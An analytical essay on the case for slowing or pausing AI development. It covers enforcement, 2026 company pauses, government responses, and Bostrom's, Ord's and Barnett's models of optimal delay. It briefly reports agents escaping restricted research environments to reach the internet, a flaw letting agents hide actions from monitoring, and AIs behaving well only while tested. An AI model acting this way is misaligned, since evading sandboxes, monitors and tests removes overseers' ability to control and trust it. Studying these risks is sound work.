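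States have the same problem and trust each other less. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of models. These measures could make it safer for the United States to slow down alone by giving its companies more time to be careful, and thezvi thinks the American lead is even larger than Amodei says. But they may also make a joint slowdown harder, because China is less likely to join one if it sees the whole plan as a way to keep it behind.

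### How much power enforcement needs

An effective ban might require governments to monitor every powerful computer. People who fear tyranny more than AI can accept the first two premises and still refuse to give anyone that much power.

This objection grows stronger the longer the slowdown lasts. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 advanced chips today. Inspectors can find that many because they fill a large building and use a lot of electricity. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training the same model would take about 123 chips after four years and one or two after eight. Inspecting large data centres could be enough to enforce a two-year pause, but enforcing a ban for a decade would mean inspecting offices and homes too.

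Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They suggest that monitoring might have to start at about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and they would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI. The ban would make the threshold shrink more slowly, but it would censor a branch of science. Someone who puts r close to 1 can reasonably think that worthwhile, but for someone who puts r at 5 per cent, a state with these powers could be the greater danger, particularly if it kept them after the threat from AI had passed.

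A coordinated slower pace is much less intrusive. Only a handful of companies can train the leading models at present, so evaluators could inspect them all without searching anybody's home. The companies would give up some privacy, but that is a smaller sacrifice than if everybody who owns a computer had to do the same. Companies could still come to control the people who oversee them, but that objection applies to almost any regulation.

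### Can people learn safety without going faster?

Barnett argues that products become safer because people use them and fix what goes wrong. This is also an argument against a pause. If researchers need more capable models to find out how such models fail, a pause would leave them with nothing new to study.

But a limit on training new models doesn't stop anyone from using existing ones. Millions of people could go on finding faults in today's systems while researchers worked out the causes. OpenAI's pause in September is a modest example. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet and communicate with one another when they should have been isolated. OpenAI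 learned this and repaired the flaws without first training a stronger model.

These were security failures, which engineers can often repair once they know about them. The example is less relevant to alignment, because a system might behave well until it is capable enough to gain from behaving badly. Studying weaker models might not reveal this, and building the stronger model would, but perhaps too late to correct it. The objection therefore supports moving in small steps with time between them, and is a better argument against an indefinite ban than against a slower pace.

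### Tactics that defeat their own purpose

Some opponents of a pause are as worried about catastrophe as its supporters. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about reducing catastrophic risks should oppose a pause. He thinks the current enthusiasm for a pause will not last, the versions governments are most likely to adopt would set safety back, and calls for one are making the politics of AI worse. Nick Bostrom has also warned about badly implemented pauses.

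*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* accuses Leicht of collecting claims without arguing for them. It also notes that he describes a pause as something a government could enact, which concedes a good deal to his opponents. But his more specific worry, about the moratorium on data centres proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, deserves an answer. If the moratorium applied only in the United States, it would limit the growth of computing power there, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres and build new ones abroad. Supporters of a slowdown have to consider whether such a law would be a first step towards a better one or a substitute for it.

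Comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* contain the same dispute. Its critics defend a temporary national pause as a way to gain time for international rules. The reply is that a global pause is very unlikely, so they must also defend the national pause for the case where nothing follows it. That seems right, and the model likewise implies that people should judge a safer path by what happens if adoption fails as well as if it succeeds.

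Accelerationists may also end up slowing AI down. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did lasting damage to public support for nuclear power, although it kills far fewer people than fossil fuels do. If a company rushes out an AI that causes a visible disaster, frightened voters might demand restrictions that last for decades. Accelerationists who think long term therefore have a reason to accept moderate safety rules now.

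Some people have argued, partly as a joke, that campaigners for a slowdown should cheer on reckless AI companies. If only disasters persuade the public, preventing small accidents may remove the warnings that would have led to a slowdown. This is worse advice than telling accelerationists to accept moderate rules. Those rules are a small sacrifice for an accelerationist, whereas a campaigner who hopes for a useful accident can't choose how large it will be. The worst dangers may also arrive without a small warning first.

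### What the companies did in 2026

Companies are less willing to restrain themselves when each expects the others to race. In February, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by itself if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By June it had made another pledge, which Tech Trenches describes as applying only if every rival did the same.

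The later measures went further, though all were short or limited in scope.

| | What stopped | For how long | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, summer** | All access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Several weeks | US export controls |
| **OpenAI, September** | Further training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | The company's own decision after a model reached the internet |
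| **Anthropic, November** | The start of main training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | The company's own decision to improve security and alignment |
| **Anthropic, November** | Use of each new leading model in research to make later ones more capable | 14 days for each model | The company's own experiment |

OpenAI's pause ended quickly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company spoke of a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. This is evidence that the company feels the pressure described in the table of payoffs, but also that it was willing to stop briefly anyway. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had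 found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic's postponement is longer, and the company says it will extend the delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. The 14-day wait could also become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Models that Anthropic considers safe to use internally can still do security and safety research during the wait.

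Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's delay of a training run, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, and the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it had told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month, and because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The delay is probably real, but rivals have little reason to match it if they cannot check it.

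Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This weaker restraint might reduce misuse, but it would not limit recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

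### What the governments did

Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter agree that companies need governments to make a slowdown apply to everyone. President Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from the international management of AI.

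The refusal came even though the US government can hold back a leading model within weeks when it sees a threat to national security. Earlier in the year, export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two models entirely. Fortune reports that OpenAI also had to release GPT-5.6 more slowly and limit what different groups of users could do with it, because officials thought it was about as capable as the suspended models. However, both measures restricted who could use finished models, and a slowdown would also have to limit the training of new ones.

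In late September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it may help companies that already want to reassure one another, but it gives nobody the power to punish a company that would rather race.

This leaves uptake (u) low for any delay that lasts years. The two companies that have gone furthest are both American and have accepted delays of days or weeks, whereas u depends on every developer and state that matters. An optimist could still believe in uptake of 11 per cent, which the earlier example required when delay lost little value. The 59 per cent it required when delay lost more value is hard to believe while both governments reject the idea.

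The United States and China have begun to talk, and in September they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further discussions. The hotline doesn't limit training. But if both governments came to think that racing was as dangerous as it is in the 40 per cent column of the table, each would wait as long as it could see that the other was waiting. To see that, they would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

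## Models of when waiting is worth its cost

A six-week delay and a thirty-year delay are both slowdowns, but someone who supports one may find the other absurd. To choose between them, people need to know how much safer each extra year would make AI and what they would lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026) assigns numbers to both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

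His analysis is person-affecting, meaning it counts only the interests of people who exist now. It sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. In 2003 he had argued that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays could be worthwhile. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will, and about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. He objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play is safe.

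### Launching now or never

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would produce medicine that keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of healthy people that age die each year. If that rate never rose, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

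Let x be the risk that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 66.7 per cent.

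This does not make a 97 per cent risk acceptable. At a risk of 96 per cent, launching today raises life expectancy from 40 years to 56, but that average comes entirely from a 4 per cent chance of living for many centuries. In the other 96 per cent of cases, everybody dies today. Launching in five years might also be better than launching today, even when launching today is better than never launching.

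Average life expectancy can also rise while most people lose. One commenter under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that only billionaires would get the longer lives. Suppose launching carries a 50 per cent risk of death and the new medicine reaches only some of the survivors. Launching still raises the average if more than about 3 per cent of people get the medicine, although the rest, up to about 97 per cent, would face the same risk and gain nothing.

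Another commenter noticed that a footnote lets x stand for the share of the population that dies. The same arithmetic would then favour killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they also count against judging a launch by average life expectancy alone.

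### Why the best delay rises and then falls

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that research removes a fixed proportion g of the remaining risk each year. An initial risk p₀ then falls after t years to

p(t) = p₀(1 − g)^t = p₀e^(−λt), where λ = −ln(1 − g).

Until the launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, a year. After a successful launch the rate drops to m₁, which is 1/1,400. If the launch happens at time t, life expectancy today is

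E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p(t))/m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

If the risk is already at or below p*, it is best to launch immediately. Otherwise it is best to wait until the risk falls to p*, which takes ln(p₀/p*)/λ years. The table applies this rule to an initial risk of 50 per cent.

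| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

During a one-year wait, about 2.5 per cent of people die. At a 50 per cent risk, only half of them would have survived the launch, so waiting lowers survival by about 1.25 percentage points. If research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk a year, the gain is half a point, and waiting is a mistake. If it removes 10 per cent, the gain is five points. That gain shrinks over time because there is less risk left to remove. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 18.6 per cent, and waiting another year would save about as many people as it lost.

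With a 50 per cent initial risk, waiting becomes worthwhile once research removes more than about 2.3 per cent of the risk a year. The best delay is longest, about 9.6 years, when research removes 7 or 8 per cent a year. Research faster than this shortens the best delay because little risk is soon left to remove.

The delay of 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. Lower initial risks justify much less waiting. With the same 10 per cent progress, the best delay is about eight months at an initial risk of 20 per cent and zero at 5 per cent. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper wrongly gives a delay of 14.3 years; a reader on LessWrong found that the formula gives 31.4.

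### When no safer path exists

In the top row of the table, as in the simple model, launching immediately is best when there is no safer path to wait for, even at a risk of 50 per cent. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions so far should therefore reject the conditional view that accelerating AI is right only if its dangers are easy to avoid.

One of those assumptions is that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as a year now. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, which makes a year of life a century from now count for about a twentieth of a year today. The 40 years people expect without superintelligence are then worth 18.2 present years, and the 1,400 years are worth only 32.6. A 50 per cent risk reduces the 32.6 to 16.3, which is less than 18.2. So at that level of risk, if research makes no progress, the best choice changes from launching at once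 to never launching.

Even with discounting, the conditional view doesn't fully hold. With no progress, launching at once is still best at any risk below about 44 per cent. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, that limit would rise to 72 per cent, and people should again accept the 50 per cent gamble.

In the simple model, w is the value of never building superintelligence. With Bostrom's figures, w is about 0.03 without discounting, so almost any gamble is worth taking, and 0.56 with a 3 per cent discount rate. Nobody has ever had to choose between years of life several centuries apart, so there is little evidence about which discount rate people would want.

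When safety research makes good progress, the discount rate hardly matters. If research removes 10 per cent of a 50 per cent risk each year, discounting lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If it removes half the risk each year, the best delay stays at 3.9 years. So people with very different attitudes to the distant future could still agree on how long to wait if they agreed on how fast safety research was progressing.

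### Caution, old age and poverty

Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life should double or end at once. Bostrom represents this reluctance by making each additional year worth a little less than the one before. If x is a person's total of future years, adjusted for quality and discounted, its value is

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

He sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Twice as much life is then only 1.67 times as good, so the person declines the coin toss. Suppose again that life after superintelligence is twice as good, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and the risk starts at 50 per cent, with research removing 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. With this level of caution, the best delay is 8.4 years instead of 6.7, and the risk that everyone dies is still about 21 per cent at launch.

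The caution is fairly mild. A person with this γ would accept the coin toss if winning multiplied their remaining life by 2.6. Ignoring discounting, a 40-year-old who expected to reach 80 would accept a coin toss between dying today and living to about 142. Many people would probably refuse that too, and they should want a longer delay than Bostrom's tables show.

Using the average person also hides a conflict between the old and the young. Suppose one person has 8 years left to live and another has 60. Under the basic formula, with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the older person should want an immediate launch, while the younger one should want to wait almost 13 years.

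Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Old and sick people have the least time to wait, and people whose lives are miserable lose less if the launch fails. He points out that people in poor countries are younger on average but still have fewer years left than people in rich countries. This argument assumes that the new medicine would reach the poor. If it didn't, they would take the same risk as everybody else for much less benefit.

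The best launch date also depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think that a person has had a full life by about seventy and gains little from living longer. On that view the young have most to lose, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would endanger their grandchildren to do so. Bostrom expects people's concern for their grandchildren and for their grandparents to roughly cancel out.

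### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The basic model assumes that safety research is equally productive every year. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers will have the real system to study and can use its abilities in their research. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy problems. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then taking care over deploying it.

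In one of his scenarios, AGI is already available. During a pause, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the following five years and 2 per cent a year from then on. A risk of 50 per cent drops to about 26 per cent in the first 1.3 years. Another year would remove little more than one percentage point, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. The best pause is less than four months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

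The same reasoning can favour acceleration before AGI arrives. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, that the risk is now 50 per cent, and that research will remove 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. If people could have AGI immediately, the best choice under this model would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. The risk at launch would be about 26 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent if they waited the ten years and then took the same pause. The earlier launch is still better because more than a fifth of the people now alive would die in those ten years, and because discounting lowers the value of a better life that starts later.

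Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment gives some support to the idea of a later burst of progress. But the strategy works only if developers can stop at the right moment. Bostrom notes that no company leads by more than a few months, a lead that might cover only the first and fastest period of research. He also admits that there may be no single moment of launch, since companies could gradually improve AI and build it into the economy.

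Another problem is that his model includes the risk of catastrophe only at launch, whereas a powerful system could do damage while people are still studying it. OpenAI's September pause came after one of its models reached the internet, and a system awaiting release might do the same. The safety of the pause after AGI therefore depends on the security around the system, which a company that had hurried to get there might have neglected.

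Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Each time research has removed a fifth of the risk, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They should then launch early if the system keeps passing and continue the research if it fails, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

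In the scenario where AGI is already available, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If the five-year period of research goes twice as fast, testing instead shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because developers no longer hold back systems that look safe. A single pass hardly distinguishes a system with a 10 per cent risk, which passes nine times in ten, from one with a 20 per cent risk, which passes eight times in ten. The model also leaves out the possibility that a dangerous AI recognises a test and behaves well until it is over.

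Medical progress could change the best length for a pause as much as safety research could. If people stopped ageing before the launch, far fewer would die during the wait. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause would then rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. If narrow tool AI helped to find treatments for ageing, it would therefore also make a long delay to superintelligence more acceptable to people alive now.

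### When a pause goes wrong

All these calculations assume that people can choose a launch date and keep to it. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause might fail. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. If campaigners call for a pause that never happens and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning. An exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into the armed forces, where outsiders would see less of it and developers would focus more on destructive uses.

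A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps finding a reason to wait. Governments might likewise keep postponing a launch. Leaders would rarely be very old or very ill, so each new group could have its own reasons for waiting.

By his formulas, when research removes 10 per cent of a 50 per cent risk each year, the 9.4-year delay is better than launching at once only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 24 per cent. When research removes 90 per cent a year, the 1.7-year delay is worthwhile if that chance is below about 49 per cent. A short pause that quickly makes AI safer is therefore worthwhile even if people don't much trust politicians to end it.

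In the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the launch should happen when the risk falls to p*, whenever anybody does the calculation. If the best delay is three years today, it will be shorter next year because the risk will have fallen by then. One commenter on the paper argued instead that the model would give three years again next year, leading to endless postponement.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on safety, since that requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A national moratorium could last longer and is more likely to push AI work into the armed forces. A worldwide prohibition with good inspections might prevent that shift to military work, but he thinks it would be the hardest pause to lift.

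Another commenter objected that many items on the list describe a pause that fails, and so aren't arguments against one that succeeds. But people have to weigh both outcomes, and Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so readers can't compare them with the benefits in his tables. He says the analysis does not support any particular policy.

### Humanity's survival and economic growth

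Bostrom summarises several earlier models, most of which took the impersonal view. In a 2021 model, Binder compared the risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that some other disaster destroys humanity first. People should launch when the chance of success is growing, in proportion, no faster than the yearly risk of other disasters. If that yearly risk is h, and the risk from AI falls steadily at the rate λ, they should wait until the AI risk has fallen to

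p* = h/(h + λ).

This is almost Bostrom's formula, but with a very different death rate. An average person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, while humanity's chance of extinction from other causes might be 0.1 per cent. If research removes 10 per cent of the AI risk each year, people who care about humanity's survival should wait until that risk is just below 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, this would take about 38 years instead of 9.4.

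The conditional view also has trouble in Binder's model. If λ is zero, p* is 100 per cent, because other dangers would eventually destroy humanity and any chance of a successful launch is better than none. This result holds only if the yearly risk never falls towards zero by other means.

Governments may also face a higher h than humanity does. A government that expected to lose a war could rationally launch an advanced AI at a risk far too high for everybody else. A discovery that made AI safer might even tempt such a government to launch sooner, by lowering the risk to a level it would accept but other people wouldn't.

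In Charles Jones's 2024 model of economic growth, a planner decides how long to run an AI that makes people richer but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. At 1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 10 per cent after ten years and 33 per cent after forty. According to Bostrom's summary, the best stopping time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds equally to wellbeing, the planner may run the AI for a long time. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, all the doublings together add less than twice as much as the first, and the planner should stop much sooner.

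Jones also finds that people should tolerate a far greater total risk if AI reduces death rates. A rich person gains little from another doubling of income but may gain a lot from another fifty years of life. An accelerationist who expects AI to end ageing therefore has a much stronger argument than one who expects only growth. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth could also help with safety indirectly, by shortening the period in which societies can build devastating technologies but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

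### Consent and the people who come later

Bostrom's paper shocked some people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people want the trade-off in Bostrom's model. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find even 1 per cent too high.

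Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He complained that in the surgery analogy a social planner decides about the operation without considering the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient would make the final decision, and that analysing the choice could help whoever has to make it. This is a good defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the analogy, because an operation endangers only the patient who agreed to it, whereas a failed launch would also kill everyone who had refused.

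Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which here means making the bold claim that the world should hurry and retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular set of assumptions. Bostrom states his assumptions near the beginning, and his title limits the paper to "Existing People". But he presents surgery as the appropriate analogy without repeating that limit, and readers may remember the analogy better than the conditions.

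In the PDF's introduction, Bostrom says it is "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while in the LessWrong introduction he calls this "plausible". "Plausible" is more accurate, because the claim depends on medicine that nobody has invented. The concluding section is the same in both versions, and both are marked version 1.0, so the difference is not good evidence that he softened his view in response to criticism.

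The harshest criticism on LessWrong came from the user habryka, who compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he gives the view some weight alongside others but doesn't consider it correct by itself, and that studying one view at a time is a sensible way to approach a complicated question. He added that voters and governments care much more about living citizens than about everyone who might someday exist.

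Other readers complained that the model treats death as the worst outcome. One imagined a few powerful people using an obedient AI to keep everybody else in servitude. If such lives would be worse than death, the models understate the danger, and longer lifespans would make the outcome worse.

Another commenter tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. Suppose the initial risk is 20 per cent and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If only people alive today count, the best launch date is eight months away, and their life expectancy is about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 11 years and still expect to live roughly 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of almost 19.

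## Whose lives and whose future count

How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how much weight future lives get. Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" gives them as much weight as present lives.

### A hundred million years for one percentage point

1. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present, because people could spread to other planets and survive for billions of years.
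2. A life matters equally whenever somebody lives it.
3. Extinction would lose all those future lives, but a delay would lose only a tiny share of them.
4. So even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a long delay.

In the title of Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" means the loss from delay, although many later writers use the phrase for the loss from extinction, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* explains. Bostrom's starting point should appeal to accelerationists. The stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year of delay loses something. But by one estimate, a year's delay puts only about one ten-billionth of the resources humanity could ever use out of reach. At that rate, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 100 million years.

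Bostrom estimated that the future could hold more than 10^23 people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save an expected 10^14 lives, about 12,500 times the number of people now alive. Critics reject this reasoning because it makes the interests of everyone alive today count for almost nothing. A person-affecting view avoids that result because it holds that nobody loses anything by never being born, so extinction is only as bad as it is for the people it kills.

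### When progress brings the end closer

Bostrom assumed that reaching a better future sooner is good if the risk stays the same. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord found a gap in that assumption. He imagined science, institutions, morals and every other kind of progress arriving a year earlier. If life keeps improving, people at each later date are better off than they would have been. But humanity will end one day, and the value of the earlier progress depends on what causes that end.

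If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because an asteroid hits the Earth, speeding up progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final, higher quality. If humanity ends because of something it invents, that invention also arrives a year early, so humanity skips a year and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

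Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a formula for each case. Let v₀ be the value of a year at present, vₑ the value of humanity's last year, and t the number of years by which progress moves forward. The future then changes in value by about

(vₑ − v₀) × t if the date of the end is fixed, and −v₀ × t if the end moves forward too.

If a year is worth 1 now and 5 at the end, advancing progress by one year gains 4 if the date of the end is fixed and loses 1 if progress causes the end. A one-year delay has the opposite effects. With these numbers, bringing all progress forward is worthwhile unless the chance that progress causes the end is above 80 per cent.

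The gain from speeding up progress is small compared with the gain from making extinction less likely. In Ord's example, raising humanity's chance of surviving the near future from 80 to 81 per cent makes the future 1.25 per cent more valuable on average. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, most of them at a high and steady level, this is worth as much as bringing progress forward by about 12,500 years. Bringing it forward by even one year would be very hard, and Ord thinks it might take something like a year's work by everybody alive.

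An accelerationist could answer that AI would make progress permanently faster. Ord calls this a speed-up, and it can be worth far more than a one-off advance because its effect grows with time. But if somebody will eventually build AI anyway, building it a year earlier only starts the speed-up a year earlier. The e/acc belief that AI is inevitable therefore weakens any claim that the far future depends on getting AI quickly.

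Faster progress could still make humanity safer if it shortened a "time of perils", a period when people have very destructive technology but not yet the means to protect themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats extinction risk as the main crux, and finds only weak evidence that faster science makes extinction much more likely. One reason is that the dangers from biology may need no further basic discoveries, which the report considers about 50% likely. In that case, slower science would postpone cures without preventing those dangers. This reasoning is harder to apply to superintelligence, which is dangerous only once somebody builds it.

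Ord stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He is open to speeding up some kinds of progress, such as defensive technology and moral understanding, ahead of others. This is close to what Buterin wants.

### If AI inherits the future

Barnett's reply to Bostrom, published in January 2026, has three main steps:

1. An AI that killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so the universe would not lose its future.
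2. Nobody can predict how a policy will affect the world over billions of years.
3. People should therefore judge a delay mainly by its effects on those alive now, many of whom would die waiting for AI medicine.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett contrasts AI with an asteroid. An asteroid might leave nobody to settle other planets, but a hostile AI would still exist afterwards and might settle them itself. He calls the AI outcome a "catastrophe of replacement" and writes that it would be an absolute disaster for eight billion people, but not an astronomical one.

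Some disasters involving AI would kill people without leaving machines to replace them. Toby Tremlett pointed out in the comments that somebody could use AI to make a biological weapon before machines can maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop running.

Another commenter, Denkenberger, objected more generally that Barnett's conclusion requires an AI future to be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. If the human future would hold 10^23 lives and the AI future is worth 0.1 per cent less, replacement loses the equivalent of 10^20 lives. For the loss to be only eight billion lives, the two futures would have to match in value to within about one part in 12 trillion. The same arithmetic would favour replacement if the AI future were slightly better, so the answer depends heavily on what the successors would be like.

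Barnett thinks advanced AIs would matter morally. Bostrom has warned of "a Disneyland without children", a civilisation of unconscious machines, and Barnett answers that this warning wrongly treats biology as special. But even if some computers could be conscious, it doesn't follow that every capable one would be.

Conscious successors might also be very unlike people. Dylan Richardson suggested that an AI might have only brief experiences that end with each task, or feel agony that eases only when humans approve of its work. It might be many minds or one. Counting 10^23 future lives makes little sense if nobody knows what would qualify as a life.

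Suppose the successors have a 60 per cent chance of being conscious and, if they are, a two-in-three chance of a future as good as humanity's. If every other outcome is worth nothing, their future is worth 40 per cent of ours on average. Replacing humanity then loses 60 per cent of the value at stake instead of all of it, which hardly affects Bostrom's argument. The loss could be larger, because some outcomes, such as a galaxy of suffering machines, would be worse than nothing.

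### Would replacement be a good thing?

Some people would welcome AI successors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward, explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
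3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people who have enhanced themselves with it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He thinks this is something to be proud of. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people are beginning to design intelligent things that can design others. He ranks this with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. In the abstract for a talk, Sutton, in *The future of AI*, recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has also argued that it would be wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

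The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because the cleverest people rarely run countries, and laws and institutions often keep power away from those who would be best at seizing it. Those protections might not hold against a superintelligence, but whether they do depends partly on what people do beforehand.

Patel accepted all four steps and still wasn't reassured. He said Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would not want to hand power to it. Sutton thinks humanity's record is poor enough to make change attractive. Patel replied that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of revolution was on offer. Patel would teach AI to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, somewhat as parents teach children, without planning its whole life.

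Sutton partly agreed, and added that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because an AI that killed everyone would impose change in the most extreme way possible. His view therefore supports a gradual handover that people choose, and gives no reason to accept a risk of extinction. If successors are coming anyway, there is also time to make them good ones.

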